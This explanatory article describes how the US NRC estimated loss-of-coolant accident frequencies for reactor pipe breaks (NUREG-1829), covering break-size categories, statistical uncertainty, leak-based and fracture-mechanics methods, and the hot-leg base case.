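# Estimating loss-of-coolant accident frequencies from service data and expert judgment

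## Pipe breaks, break sizes and the rule that needed a frequency

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a breach of a nuclear reactor's coolant boundary that leaks water faster than the plant's normal makeup system can replace it. The boundary consists of the reactor vessel, the pipes connected to it, and the pumps, valves and other components that carry the same water. In the early 2000s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, needed to know how often such breaches occur at each size, from a half-inch hole to the complete severance of a pipe some 30 inches across. A few of the smallest had happened, mostly ruptures of thin steam generator tubes, but no medium or large breach had ever occurred.

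Because there were almost no loss-of-coolant accidents to count, the NRC asked twelve specialists in pipes, metals and reactor operation to estimate how often such accidents would occur. It published the results in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, as a draft in 2005 and in final form in 2008. Engineers usually cite the report as NUREG-1829.

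### What a pipe break does to a reactor

American power reactors come in two types, and both use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. In a pressurized-water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the water liquid at around 600 °F (315 °C). This water passes its heat through the tubes of a steam generator to a second, separate loop of water, which boils and drives the turbine. A boiling-water reactor (BWR) has no second loop. The water boils in the reactor vessel, and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The fuel in both types is uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding.

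When a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and much of the hot water flashes into steam and escapes through the break. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive fission products keep decaying in the fuel, and at the moment of shutdown they still produce heat equal to several percent of the reactor's full power. Without water around it, the cladding heats up, and the hot zirconium reacts with steam to produce hydrogen and more heat. The fuel melts if nothing interrupts this sequence.

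The emergency core cooling system is a set of tanks, pumps and pipes that inject water into the reactor when the normal supply cannot keep up. The system's task depends on the size of the break. A small break leaves the reactor at high pressure, so the pumps must push a modest flow against that pressure. A very large break can empty the vessel in well under a minute, so the system must supply a much larger flow almost immediately.

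### The largest pipe as the design basis

Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*, which dates from 1974, sets out what the emergency system must be able to handle. It requires each plant's operator to calculate how the system would perform in LOCAs of many sizes and locations, up to a break equivalent to the double-ended rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system. In every calculation, the cladding must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), oxidation must not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the core must keep a shape that water can still cool. The system must then keep removing decay heat for as long as the fuel produces it.

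The largest break on that list is the double-ended guillotine break, in which the pipe parts completely and coolant flows from both ends, so the opening is twice the pipe's cross-section. Under Appendix K, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that prescribes a standard method of analysis, the analyst must treat such breaks as instantaneous. This hypothetical event generally sets the limiting condition for the analysis, so it strongly affects how big and how fast the emergency equipment must be.

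NRC said that a guillotine break of the largest pipe was widely recognized as extremely unlikely, and argued that preparing for it took resources out of proportion to the risk. Some of that effort might do more for safety if plants directed it at more likely accidents. In February 2000 the Commission approved a plan that gave priority to re-examining the rule on a "risk-informed" basis, which considers how likely an accident is as well as how bad it would be. An NRC advisory committee backed the work in 2001. The industry also wanted the change, and Pietrangelo (2002), writing for the trade association NEI, petitioned the agency to let plants use an alternative to the largest-pipe break. On March 31, 2003 the Commission directed its staff to consider a revised design-basis break size.

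The proposal would have split the range of breaks at a "transition break size" and applied less strict assumptions above it, though in July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still covered breaks up to the size of the largest pipe. The choice of transition size depends on how quickly breaks become rarer as they get larger. Relaxing the assumptions at 10 inches might be justified if breaks above that size were a thousand times rarer than breaks above 3 inches, but not if they were nearly as common.

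Poloski and colleagues had prepared estimates of pipe-break frequency for the agency in 1999, but these were too coarse for this purpose. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005) explained that they did not distinguish among breaks with effective diameters above 6 inches. One number covered everything from a 6-inch hole to the loss of a 30-inch pipe, the range in which a regulator would want to set a cutoff. The estimates also left out parts other than pipes, such as the nozzles through which control rods enter the vessel, and they were based only on past operation. Meanwhile, PWRs had begun to show primary water stress corrosion cracking (PWSCC), which results from stress and water chemistry acting together and had rarely appeared in the earlier records.

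### Six sizes of break

Earlier risk studies sorted LOCAs into small, medium and large by the flow of water needed to make up the loss. The panel kept those thresholds and added three more within the "large" class. The flows are in US gallons per minute (gpm), and each diameter is that of a round hole that would leak liquid coolant at the given flow.

| LOCA category | Flow, more than | PWR break diameter | BWR break diameter | Older class |
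|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 gpm | about ½ inch | about ½ inch | Small |
| 2 | 1,500 gpm | about 1⅝ inches | about 1⅞ inches | Medium |
| 3 | 5,000 gpm | about 3 inches | about 3¼ inches | Large |
| 4 | 25,000 gpm | about 7 inches | about 7 inches | Large |
| 5 | 100,000 gpm | about 14 inches | about 18 inches | Large |
| 6 | 500,000 gpm | about 31 inches | about 41 inches | Large |

The panelists were mostly specialists in structures, materials and fracture, who think in terms of the size of an opening rather than the flow through it, so NRC supplied a conversion. For a moderate break in a PWR, it assumed a flow of 687 gpm through each square inch of opening. A flow of 5,000 gpm therefore needs about 7.3 square inches, the area of a circle roughly 3 inches across. Steam carries less mass through a hole of the same size, so a BWR steam line would need an opening more than 4 inches across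 to reach that threshold. These conversions are rough because real discharge rates depend on the location of the break and the conditions upstream of it, and NRC warned that some applications might need plant-specific calculations.

The diameter of the hole can also differ from that of the pipe. A 14-inch hole could be a partial fracture in a much larger pipe, a single open end of a 14-inch pipe, or a guillotine break in a 10-inch pipe, whose two open ends together have about the area of one 14-inch opening. In a PWR, Category 6 corresponds to the complete rupture of the hot leg, the large pipe that carries heated water from the vessel to the steam generator. BWRs have no pipe that could leak so fast, so there the category can only mean a catastrophic failure of the reactor vessel.

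Each category is cumulative. Category 3 covers every break that leaks more than 5,000 gpm, including all those in Categories 4, 5 and 6, so the frequencies can only fall from one row to the next, and adding them would count the larger breaks more than once. The panel chose this form because it matched its members' fracture calculations and studies of operating experience. It also suits the regulator's question. The case for relaxing the rules above 14 inches depends on how often a break of 14 inches or more occurs, which is the Category 5 figure for PWRs.

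Older studies used bands instead. A user can recover the mean frequency for a band by subtracting one category's mean from another's, so Category 2 minus Category 3 gives the mean frequency of breaks between 1,500 and 5,000 gpm. Percentiles can't be subtracted this way. This hardly matters in practice, because the difference between a band's frequency and its cumulative counterpart is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

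### What the frequencies cover

The panel estimated frequencies only for LOCAs that begin when a passive component, one with no moving parts, fails on the reactor side of the plant, where operators cannot close a valve to isolate the leak and where aging can make the failure worse. These components include pipes, vessels, nozzles, valve bodies and steam generator tubes. The panel excluded valves that stick open and pump seals that wear through, which happen often enough to count directly, as well as damage from outside, such as a crane dropping its load. A risk analyst who wants the total frequency of LOCAs has to add the frequencies of these excluded events.

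The estimates also exclude earthquakes and severe water hammer, a violent pressure surge that can follow a sudden change of flow. NRC told the panel to consider only loads that a plant would experience more often than about once in a hundred years, partly because the effects of an earthquake depend heavily on the site and the design, and many panelists had no expertise in them. A separate NRC study covered earthquakes. This is still a substantial omission for the biggest breaks, because an exceptional load is one of the more plausible causes of failure in a thick, sound pipe.

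The estimates are averages for the whole fleet of each reactor type, with no separate figures for individual plants or manufacturers. Panelists were to allow for a design they thought more prone to breaks than the rest if, for example, twenty PWRs shared it, but to ignore it if only one or two plants had it. The three sets of estimates are for 25, 40 and 60 years of operation, which represented the fleet's average age at the time, the end of the original license and the end of a renewed one. For the two later dates, NRC did not specify whether to estimate the frequency in that year or an average over the period leading up to it, so the panelists chose for themselves. NRC judged that the difference would be slight because it expected frequencies to change gradually.

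Finally, the panel was to assume that plants follow the applicable codes and carry out required inspections. It was not to consider counterfeit materials, skipped inspections or blatant departures from approved operation. This exclusion was incomplete, because some of the failures in the historical records occurred at plants with poor safety practices. NRC acknowledged that anyone who extrapolates from those records assumes that similar lapses will continue at a similar rate. The panel also assumed that reactors would continue to operate much as they had before. A large increase in a plant's power output, for example, could change temperatures and flow rates enough to make past experience a poor guide.

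### Frequencies and their uncertainty

Frequencies throughout are per reactor-year, meaning one reactor existing for one calendar year. The 1999 estimates put large breaks in PWRs at about 4 per million reactor-years, or one break in 250,000 years at a single plant and one in 2,500 years across a fleet of a hundred. For events this rare, multiplying the frequency by a length of time gives very nearly the probability of an event in that time, so one such plant would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of a large break over 40 years.

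Nobody knows the true frequency, though, so each estimate is a probability distribution over possible frequencies, summarized by its median, 5th percentile, 95th percentile and mean. The expert thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median, with a 5 percent chance of being below the 5th percentile and a 5 percent chance of being above the 95th. The mean is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by how probable the expert thinks each one is.

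NRC built its analysis on the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows the familiar bell curve. This suits a quantity that people know only to within some factor, because "ten times higher" and "ten times lower" are then equally far from the median. If *m* is the median and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then:

- 5th percentile = *m* × e^(−1.645σ)
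- 95th percentile = *m* × e^(1.645σ)
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

In a bell curve, 5 percent of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center. The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, and it measures how unsure an expert is. An error factor of 10 means the expert sees one chance in twenty that the true value is more than ten times his median.

NRC's summary results give an error factor of about 67 for the largest PWR breaks (Category 6). Sigma is then ln(67)/1.645, or about 2.56, and the mean is e^(sigma²/2), or about 26, times the median. If the median were one break in a billion reactor-years, the mean would be about 26 in a billion.

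The mean exceeds the median because the distribution is symmetrical in factors but not in amounts. A frequency ten times the median is above it by nine times the median, while a frequency one tenth of the median is below it by only nine tenths of the median. High values therefore raise the mean much more than low values reduce it. In this example the mean is at roughly the 90th percentile, so the expert thinks there is about a 90 percent chance that the true frequency is lower than his own mean. More than four fifths of the mean comes from the top 5 percent of the distribution.

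The effect grows quickly with uncertainty. The mean is 25 percent above the median at an error factor of 3 and 2.7 times the median at an error factor of 10. If two experts gave the same median but error factors of 10 and 67, their means would differ by a factor of about ten. This difference matters because, for rare events, the mean frequency is very nearly the probability that an expert should assign to a break at a given plant in the coming year.

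It also makes the mean depend heavily on the least-known part of the curve. With an error factor of 67, the top 0.1 percent of the distribution contributes about 30 percent of the mean. NRC cut off the upper tail at the 99.9th percentile before calculating means. It also let the upper and lower halves of each curve have different widths, and its published figures pool the answers of several experts. As a result, the ratio of mean to median in its Category 6 results for PWRs is about 24, slightly below the 26 that the simple formula gives.

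## What failure counts and leak records can show

A record with no medium or large LOCAs is still somewhat informative, because one would probably have happened if such breaks were common. A short calculation based on this reasoning gives an upper limit on their frequency.

### Zero breaks in a few thousand reactor-years

Suppose breaks occur at random, at a constant frequency of λ (lambda) per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is then e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper limit is the value of λ at which this chance drops to 5 percent. At any higher frequency, a record with no breaks would be even less likely. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/T.

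NUREG/CR-5750 (Poloski and colleagues, 1999) used 3,362 reactor-years of PWR operation, which NRC says came from pooling American plants with "Western-style" plants abroad. For BWRs, it used only American experience, totaling 710 reactor-years. Dividing 3 by these totals gives upper limits of about 9 in 10,000 per year for PWRs and 4 in 1,000 per year for BWRs. Lowering the limit to one in a million per year would take three million reactor-years, or 30,000 years of operation for a fleet of a hundred reactors.

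The limit falls slowly as operating experience accumulates. NRC's 2007 literature review, *Probabilities of Failure and Uncertainty Estimate Information for Passive Components*, describes a database called PIPExp that covered 3,621 years of PWR operation worldwide by the end of 2002. That much experience lowers the limit to about 8 in 10,000. Simulations have the same problem. When NRC later ran a fracture program on one PWR case and got no LOCA of any size, it could report only a 95 percent upper bound.

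The limit is also only an upper bound, not an estimate of the frequency. A record with no breaks is compatible with a frequency of 3 in 10,000 or one in a billion. The limit also does not help in choosing a transition break size, because zero breaks above 3 inches and zero breaks above 30 inches produce the same limit.

Counting works much better for steam generator tubes, which have ruptured repeatedly. Poloski and colleagues estimate about 7 ruptures per 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly seven per decade across a hundred PWRs. Past ruptures may still be a poor guide to future ones, because many plants have since replaced their steam generators or changed their water chemistry.

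### Pipelines as a substitute for reactors

In 1975, when the government study WASH-1400 made the first systematic estimate of pipe breaks in reactors, the industry had fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience. The zero-event limit was then 1.5 percent per year, too high to be useful. WASH-1400 therefore looked at other pipes, including those in naval and experimental reactors and in British military service. Oil and gas pipelines had the most comprehensive records, so the study started from pipeline failures and adjusted for the length of pipe in a nuclear plant.

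This gave mean frequencies of 3,000 small, 800 medium and 300 large breaks per million reactor-years. The figures were the same for both reactor types because the pipeline records contained no information about the difference between them.

Gas pipelines are a poor proxy for reactor piping. Their materials, quality control and inspections are mostly inferior, and their most common cause of failure is outside damage, such as from construction equipment, which seldom threatens pipes inside a reactor building. WASH-1400 recognized this and accepted the figures as deliberately high, but could not determine how much too high they were.

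Later experience can test some of these figures but not others. At 3,000 small pipe breaks per million reactor-years, about ten should have occurred in the 3,362 PWR reactor-years, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 24,000. The small-break figure is therefore clearly wrong for PWRs. At 800 medium breaks per million reactor-years, the expected number is 2.7 and the chance of seeing none is 7 percent. At 300 large breaks per million reactor-years, the expected number is about one and the chance of seeing none is 36 percent, so the absence of large breaks is little evidence against a frequency taken from oil and gas pipelines.

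NUREG-1150, an NRC risk study whose estimates date from 1987, started with the WASH-1400 figures and revised them to account for the years in which no break occurred. This method is a Bayesian update: the analyst begins with a prior distribution for the frequency and reweights it by how well each possible frequency predicts the new evidence. In the simplest version, the prior is equivalent to *a* imaginary failures in *b* imaginary reactor-years, so its mean is *a*/*b*. After T real reactor-years with no failures, the mean becomes *a*/(*b* + T).

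An illustrative update gives each WASH-1400 figure the weight of one failure and adds 2,000 reactor-years without a failure. The small-break mean falls sevenfold, from one in 333 years to one in 2,333. The large-break mean falls by less than half, from one in 3,333 years to one in 5,333. An update with no failures corrects a prior that is far too high, but it barely changes one that is already near the limit of what the record can test.

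Poloski and colleagues used an update of this kind to estimate a small-break frequency of 400 per million, about one seventh of the WASH-1400 figure. They used a different kind of evidence for medium and large breaks.

### Multiplying leaks by the chance of a break

Reactor pipes had leaked a number of times, even though none had broken. A leak is a precursor, a lesser event that can come before the rare one, and it allows the analyst to split the problem in two:

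frequency of breaks = frequency of leaks × probability that a leaking pipe breaks

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, explains that this split is used because service records contain enough failures to estimate how often pipes need repair, but often too few to estimate how often they break. The leak frequency comes from the records, while the conditional break probability may draw on fracture calculations, engineering judgment or both.

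Poloski and colleagues took the conditional break probability from a formula by Beliczey and Schulz:

conditional break probability = 2.5 / DN

where DN is the pipe's nominal diameter in millimeters. A leaking 50 mm (2-inch) pipe thus has a 5 percent chance of breaking, a 100 mm pipe 2.5 percent and a 250 mm pipe 1 percent. The inverse relation makes geometrical sense, because a crack of a given length takes up a smaller share of a wider pipe's circumference. Above 250 mm, the study held the probability at 0.01 so as to err on the high side. For a 30-inch pipe (762 mm) the formula alone would have given about 0.0033, so this choice tripled the result.

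Working backward from the published means gives a rough count of the leaks behind them. The PWR large-break mean is 3.6 per million reactor-years. Dividing it by 0.01 gives 3.6 leaks per 10,000 reactor-years, or about 1.2 leaks over 3,362 reactor-years. The PWR medium-break mean of 30 per million reactor-years corresponds to about two leaks if the typical pipe is 50 mm across, four if it is 100 mm and six if it is 150 mm.

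A count of one is very uncertain. If exactly one leak has occurred, the 90 percent confidence interval for the number to expect in the same period runs from 0.05 to 4.7. The conditional break probability is uncertain too, and more leaks do nothing to reduce that uncertainty. Suppose that the probability has an error factor of 10, so that its σ is 1.4, and treat a count of *n* leaks as having a σ of about 1/√*n*, which is crude for small counts. For independent factors the squares add:

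σ² = 1.4² + 1/*n*

The error factor of the product is about 17 with one leak and still just over 10 with a hundred. A better leak record would improve the estimate up to a point, after which nearly all the uncertainty is in the probability of a break given a leak.

Poloski and colleagues also multiplied the BWR leak rate by 1/20 as a credit for measures plants had taken against intergranular stress corrosion cracking (IGSCC), in which cracks run along the boundaries between the metal's grains. IGSCC had caused most of the BWR leaks. Their large-break mean for BWRs is 24 per million reactor-years. Undoing the multiplication by 0.01 and then the credit gives 48 leaks per 1,000 reactor-years, or about 34 in the 710 reactor-years on record, if the credit applied to all of them. The BWR estimate is based on far more leaks than the PWR estimate, but it is lower than the WASH-1400 figure, which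 came from pipeline data, only because of the credit. Without it, the estimate would have been 480 per million.

The formula also gives little help in choosing a transition break size. The conditional probability falls by a factor of five between 50 and 250 mm. The study kept it constant above 250 mm, or about 10 inches, so the formula gives a leaking 10-inch pipe and a leaking 30-inch pipe the same chance of breaking. Any difference in their break frequencies must therefore come from their leak counts, and all the large PWR piping together had only about one leak, too few for a useful comparison.

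### Finding more of the failures

Leak-based estimates of break frequency depend on a complete count of leaks. The NRC noted that the 1999 study drew mainly on reports that plant operators file with the agency and concentrated on events that led to a reactor shutdown. Most small leaks do not cause a shutdown, so such a search would miss most of them. If the probability of a break given a leak is held fixed, finding only half the leaks halves the estimated break frequency.

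The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) was already compiling a fuller record, and by the spring of 1995 it had collected about 2,300 piping failures from nuclear and chemical plants around the world. SKI counted any crack, leak or rupture as a failure. Two years later, its *Reliability of Piping System Components* set out a way to derive failure frequencies and conditional rupture probabilities from nuclear experience going back to 1970. The compilers checked each event against several sources and looked for its metallurgical cause where they could. They also included piping outside the reactor coolant boundary, where there were more failures to learn from.

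The database held 2,416 nuclear records in 1998 and about 4,600 by June 2004. The number of American records grew from 1,880 to nearly 3,200. Some of the added records were of new events, but others dated from the 1990s, so the 1998 version must have been well short of complete. An international project of thirteen countries, including the United States, took over the work in 2002. According to SKI's *Reliability Data for Piping Components in Nordic Nuclear Power Plants* (2008), the project's database covers damage that led to repair or replacement in pipes of all sizes, with special attention to flaws that inspectors found before the pipes leaked.

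Missing records can bias the failure frequency and the conditional probability of rupture in opposite directions. Suppose an analyst estimates the conditional probability by dividing recorded ruptures by recorded failures. If half the minor failures are missing, the failure frequency is about half its true value and the conditional probability is about twice its true value, so the errors nearly cancel when the two are multiplied. They do not cancel when the conditional probability comes from an outside formula, as it did in the 1999 study. The drawback of using recorded ruptures is that the analyst must include ruptures in smaller or less important pipes, because the main reactor piping has had none.

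Including cracks that never leaked gives the analyst many more events, but the analyst must then estimate how many of those cracks would have leaked, as well as how many leaks would have become breaks.

The first major use of the Swedish data on reactor coolant piping was a 1998 study of Barsebäck-1, a Swedish BWR that closed in 1999. The study treated each cause of failure separately. For example, flow-accelerated corrosion, in which moving water wears away carbon steel, does the most damage at elbows and tees. The analyst therefore takes the failures at these fittings across many plants, calculates a rate per fitting per year and multiplies it by the number of carbon-steel elbows and tees in the plant under study. Adding the results for all relevant causes, including fatigue and stress corrosion, gives an estimate for that plant. The method requires a detailed inventory of pipe lengths,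 materials, welds and connections, but it avoids applying a fleet-wide leak rate to a plant that may have few of the vulnerable parts.

The studies reached these mean frequencies, in breaks per million reactor-years:

| Reactor type | Study | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | WASH-1400 | 3,000 | 800 | 300 |
| BWR | NUREG/CR-5750 | 400 | 26 | 24 |
| BWR | Barsebäck-1 | not estimated | 34 | 8 |
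| PWR | WASH-1400 | 3,000 | 800 | 300 |
| PWR | NUREG/CR-5750 | 400 | 30 | 3.6 |

The estimates from the two late-1990s studies are far below those in WASH-1400, by a factor of about 80 for large PWR breaks, and are fairly close to each other. The Barsebäck-1 estimate is about a third higher than the American BWR estimate for medium breaks and a third as high for large breaks. NRC attributed these differences mainly to method and the use of plant-specific data. The agreement between the studies is weaker support for their estimates than it appears, because both drew on the same industry's experience and both allowed for the measures against IGSCC.

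The estimates differ more on the effect of break size. For BWRs, large breaks are almost as frequent as medium ones in NUREG/CR-5750, but only a quarter as frequent in the Barsebäck-1 study. For PWRs, large breaks are about an eighth as frequent as medium ones in NUREG/CR-5750. A regulator trying to derive a transition break size from these estimates would have found three different relationships between break size and frequency.

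Published accounts of the 1999 study's results differ. The 2007 literature review gives the study's large-break frequency as 5 per million for both reactor types, about a fifth of the BWR figure in the table. The review lists identical values for BWRs and PWRs at every break size, which would be surprising for a study that estimated medium and large breaks from two separate leak records. The figures in NUREG-1829 are probably more reliable.

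### Breaks with no leak beforehand

In 1986 an 18-inch elbow in a feedwater line at Surry 2, a PWR in Virginia, ruptured without leaking first. The cause was flow-accelerated corrosion, which can thin a wide area of the pipe wall fairly evenly, so that the pipe breaks all at once. A narrow crack, by contrast, may penetrate the wall at one point and cause a small leak. The line was in the plant's secondary loop, so the rupture was not a LOCA, but it showed that a large pipe in a nuclear plant could break without first producing the kind of leak that the precursor method counts.

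Two more cases followed in 2001, at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany. At both plants, hydrogen collected in a pipe and exploded, tearing the pipe open. The pipe at Hamaoka belonged to the system that removes residual heat after shutdown, and the one at Brunsbüttel to an auxiliary cooling system. A search for cracks or leaks would not have predicted either event, because the pipes could have been sound until the gas exploded.

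These cases show that the equation is missing a term. The full frequency of breaks is the leak frequency times the conditional break probability, plus the frequency of breaks that have no preceding leak. NUREG/CR-5750 set the second term to zero. The leak record cannot show whether this is right, and the only direct evidence is again the absence of such breaks. For PWRs, that evidence gives an upper limit of 9 in 10,000 per year, about 250 times the study's estimate for large breaks. An engineer may have good reasons, based on knowledge of the plant rather than the failure count, to think the missing term is tiny, for instance because the main coolant pipes do not trap hydrogen or because their material resists this form of corrosion.

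The formula is also limited because Beliczey and Schulz developed it for fatigue cracks, which grow as loads rise and fall. In the BWR calculation, the analysts multiplied its break probability by a leak rate due mostly to stress corrosion. Stress corrosion cracks can extend a long way around a pipe before they penetrate the wall, and a pipe in that condition might be more likely to break than one with a short fatigue crack and the same leak. NRC did not expect the formula to hold for forms of aging other than fatigue.

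Despite these problems, most panelists considered cracks and leaks a good guide to the likelihood of a LOCA. NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*, which describes the panel's preliminary results, reports that almost all panelists based their answers on service data in some form. One advantage of service data is that they include every kind of degradation that has appeared so far, whereas a fracture model includes only the kinds its developers chose to represent.

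### A leak rate that did not stay constant

All of these calculations average over past years, so they assume that the future rate will be similar. IGSCC in BWRs is the clearest example of how this assumption can fail. This cracking takes years to develop, and reports of it were relatively rare until the late 1970s. It then turned up throughout the BWR fleet. Plants spent two or three years establishing how widespread it was and another two or three developing and applying remedies. For about four years in the early 1980s, they found cracks at roughly ten times the earlier rate. The rate then fell below its pre-1980 level.

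A long-run average can give a poor forecast when the rate of discovery changes. Suppose that plants find one crack a year for eight years, ten a year for the next four, and one every two years for the last eight. An analyst who used the average to date at the end of the eighth year would forecast one crack for the next year, a tenth of the number found. The average over all 20 years is 2.6 a year, which would be about five times too high for the following year if the recent rate continued. The rate of discovery also differs from the rate at which cracks form. Some of the cracks found in the early 1980s had probably been growing for years, and inspectors found them because they had begun to look harder.

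The 1/20 credit was meant to deal with this by adjusting old leaks to current conditions. Poloski and colleagues had evidence for it from operating experience and from calculations of how much each remedy improved reliability. But plants had used different remedies, often in combination. Some added hydrogen to the water to make it less corrosive, some reinforced welds with an extra layer of metal, and others replaced pipes with ones made of more resistant steel. A single factor cannot describe all of these equally well. German plants had meanwhile found IGSCC in some of the low-carbon steels that were supposed to resist it, which cast doubt on whether the credit would still hold decades later, near the end of a renewed license.

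PWRs were at an earlier point in the same cycle with PWSCC. In 2000, a year after Poloski and colleagues published, a weld joining a hot leg to the reactor vessel leaked at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina. The NRC identified PWSCC as the cause. Adding this large-pipe leak to the 1.2 such leaks implied by the 1999 estimate would nearly double the calculated frequency of large breaks.

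## Fracture models and the base cases given to the panel

Leak records provide little information about a form of cracking that has only just appeared, or about how it will affect a pipe over another 20 years. The main alternative is probabilistic fracture mechanics (PFM), in which an engineer simulates the same weld many times, varying the cracks, loads and material properties, and counts how often the pipe breaks. The panel received estimates from both leak records and PFM for the same five sets of pipes. For one set, the two estimates differed by a factor of ten billion.

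### How a fracture model computes a break

A PFM code follows a single weld through the life of a plant.

1. The code starts with flaws left over from welding, or lets new cracks form during service at a rate that depends on the stress and the water chemistry.
2. The cracks grow. A fatigue crack lengthens a little with every cycle of load, while a stress corrosion crack grows for as long as the metal is under stress.
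3. Inspectors examine the weld at set intervals. The deeper the crack, the better their chance of finding it, and a repair removes it from the simulation.
4. If a crack penetrates the wall, the code calculates how wide it opens and how fast it leaks. Operators can usually locate a leak of about 1 gpm, so a crack that leaks faster than this normally leads to a repair.
5. The code compares each remaining crack with the largest one the pipe can withstand. If the crack is larger, the pipe breaks, and the size of the opening gives the LOCA category.

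The break frequency for one weld is the share of simulated welds that break, divided by the number of years simulated. The analyst then adds up the frequencies for all the welds in the system. Codes handle these steps differently, and some leave steps out.

In *A Fracture Mechanics Evaluation of Reactor Piping Reliability I*, Harris, Lim and colleagues described an early model of this kind and used it to study how earthquakes affect the main coolant pipes. Such models are useful partly because an engineer can change a single remedy, such as the inspection interval, while holding everything else fixed, and can model a form of cracking before it has caused many failures.

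The results are hard to check because no large reactor pipe has broken. Modelers adjust their codes to match the cracks and small leaks that plants have found, then use the codes to calculate much larger leaks and breaks. A code that matches every recorded leak could still be wrong about these larger failures.

NRC illustrates only this last step, by calculating how likely a pipe is to fail when a hypothetical crack already passes through its wall. In one calculation the crack is in tough stainless steel, which holds until the load reaches the full strength of the remaining metal. In the other it is in weld metal, which is less tough and tears at a lower load. This change alone moves the conditional failure probability by up to five orders of magnitude. Either calculation could be realistic for a given joint, depending on its materials, how it was made and where the crack lies.

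In fracture studies from the 1980s, the median estimates for a guillotine break caused by a growing fatigue crack in PWRs built by Combustion Engineering ranged from about 1 in 17 trillion to 1 in 2 trillion per year. A pipe can also break because something else fails first. For example, an earthquake might bring down a steam generator's supports, and the falling equipment could pull the pipe apart. NRC's *Probability of Pipe Failure in the Reactor Coolant Loops* covers crack growth and these indirect breaks in separate volumes. For some Combustion Engineering plants, the median estimate for indirect breaks was as high as 6 per million years, more than ten million times the figure for crack growth.

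NRC points out that a tiny number isn't necessarily wrong. Someone who buys a one-in-a-million lottery ticket in each of three months has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of winning all three times, and that calculation is reliable because the odds are known and the draws are independent. A fracture analyst has neither advantage. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the analyst has missed a mechanism that breaks such pipes once in ten million years. That alone adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻¹⁰, per year to the mean frequency, which is a thousand times a calculated value of 1 in 10 trillion. A calculated frequency that low is best read as the frequency of breaks from the mechanism in the model.

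### Five pipes and four analysts

Panelists were to express most of their answers as ratios to a known frequency, so they needed some frequencies to start from. These were the base cases, each a fully specified component with a calculated frequency. The panel defined five for piping:

| Base case | Pipe | Diameter | Causes of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR-1 | Recirculation system | 12 and 28 inches | IGSCC |
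| BWR-2 | Feedwater line | 12 inches | Flow-accelerated corrosion, thermal fatigue |
| PWR-1 | Hot leg | 30 inches | PWSCC |
| PWR-2 | Surge line | 10 inches | PWSCC, thermal fatigue |
| PWR-3 | High-pressure injection and makeup line | 4 inches | Thermal fatigue |

The surge line joins the hot leg to the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure in a PWR. Thermal fatigue is cracking from repeated heating and cooling. Every case assumed normal loads over 60 years, with routine inspection and leak detection. BWR-1 also assumed the original water chemistry, which promotes IGSCC, and a weld overlay after 20 years. The overlay is an extra layer of metal that also squeezes cracks shut, and some plants had added one to their welds.

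Four members of the panel calculated the frequencies. They shared plant data and gave best estimates for whole piping systems, but they did not have to calculate uncertainties. Two of them, William Galyean and Bengt Lydell, worked from operating experience. Galyean had co-written the 1999 American study, and Lydell had written the Barsebäck-1 study.

Galyean worked from the top down, starting with a total frequency for all components. American reactors had run for 2,647 reactor-years without a LOCA above 100 gpm, a count that must leave out steam generator tubes. He updated a prior equivalent to half a failure with this record, which gives 0.5/2,647, or about 1.9 in 10,000 per reactor-year. He divided this total among systems and causes in proportion to their recorded cracks and leaks. For each step up in LOCA category, he reduced the frequency by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about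 3.2.

Lydell worked from the bottom up. He estimated how often each type of weld had needed repair, multiplied that by the chance of a rupture, and added up the results for all the welds. His estimated rupture frequencies also fell by a factor of roughly three per category, but he derived this factor from trends in the service record, with some engineering judgment, instead of assuming it.

The other two used PFM. David Harris ran a code called PRAISE, and Vic Chapman ran PRODIGAL, which Rolls-Royce had developed for British naval reactors. PRODIGAL simulates welding to predict the defects it leaves, then models their growth by fatigue. Chapman used his own judgment to estimate how far a crack opens once the metal around it yields and how long the crack is when it penetrates the wall. He had little experience with BWRs and analyzed only the three PWR cases.

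### The hot leg

The hot leg matters most for the regulator's question because it is one of the largest pipes in the plant. These are the four analysts' frequencies per reactor-year, averaged over the first 25 years of operation:

| LOCA category | Galyean | Lydell | Harris | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
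| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 4 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 6 | – | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | – |

Lydell's estimate is about 40,000 times Chapman's in Category 1 and more than four million times Harris's in Category 5.

Chapman's figures are low because he modeled only fatigue in flaws that were present from the start and left out PWSCC, the form of cracking that defined the case. A hot leg goes through just a few cycles of heating and cooling each year, so these flaws hardly grow. His result therefore shows that fatigue is very unlikely to break a hot leg, but it isn't an estimate of how often hot legs break from any cause.

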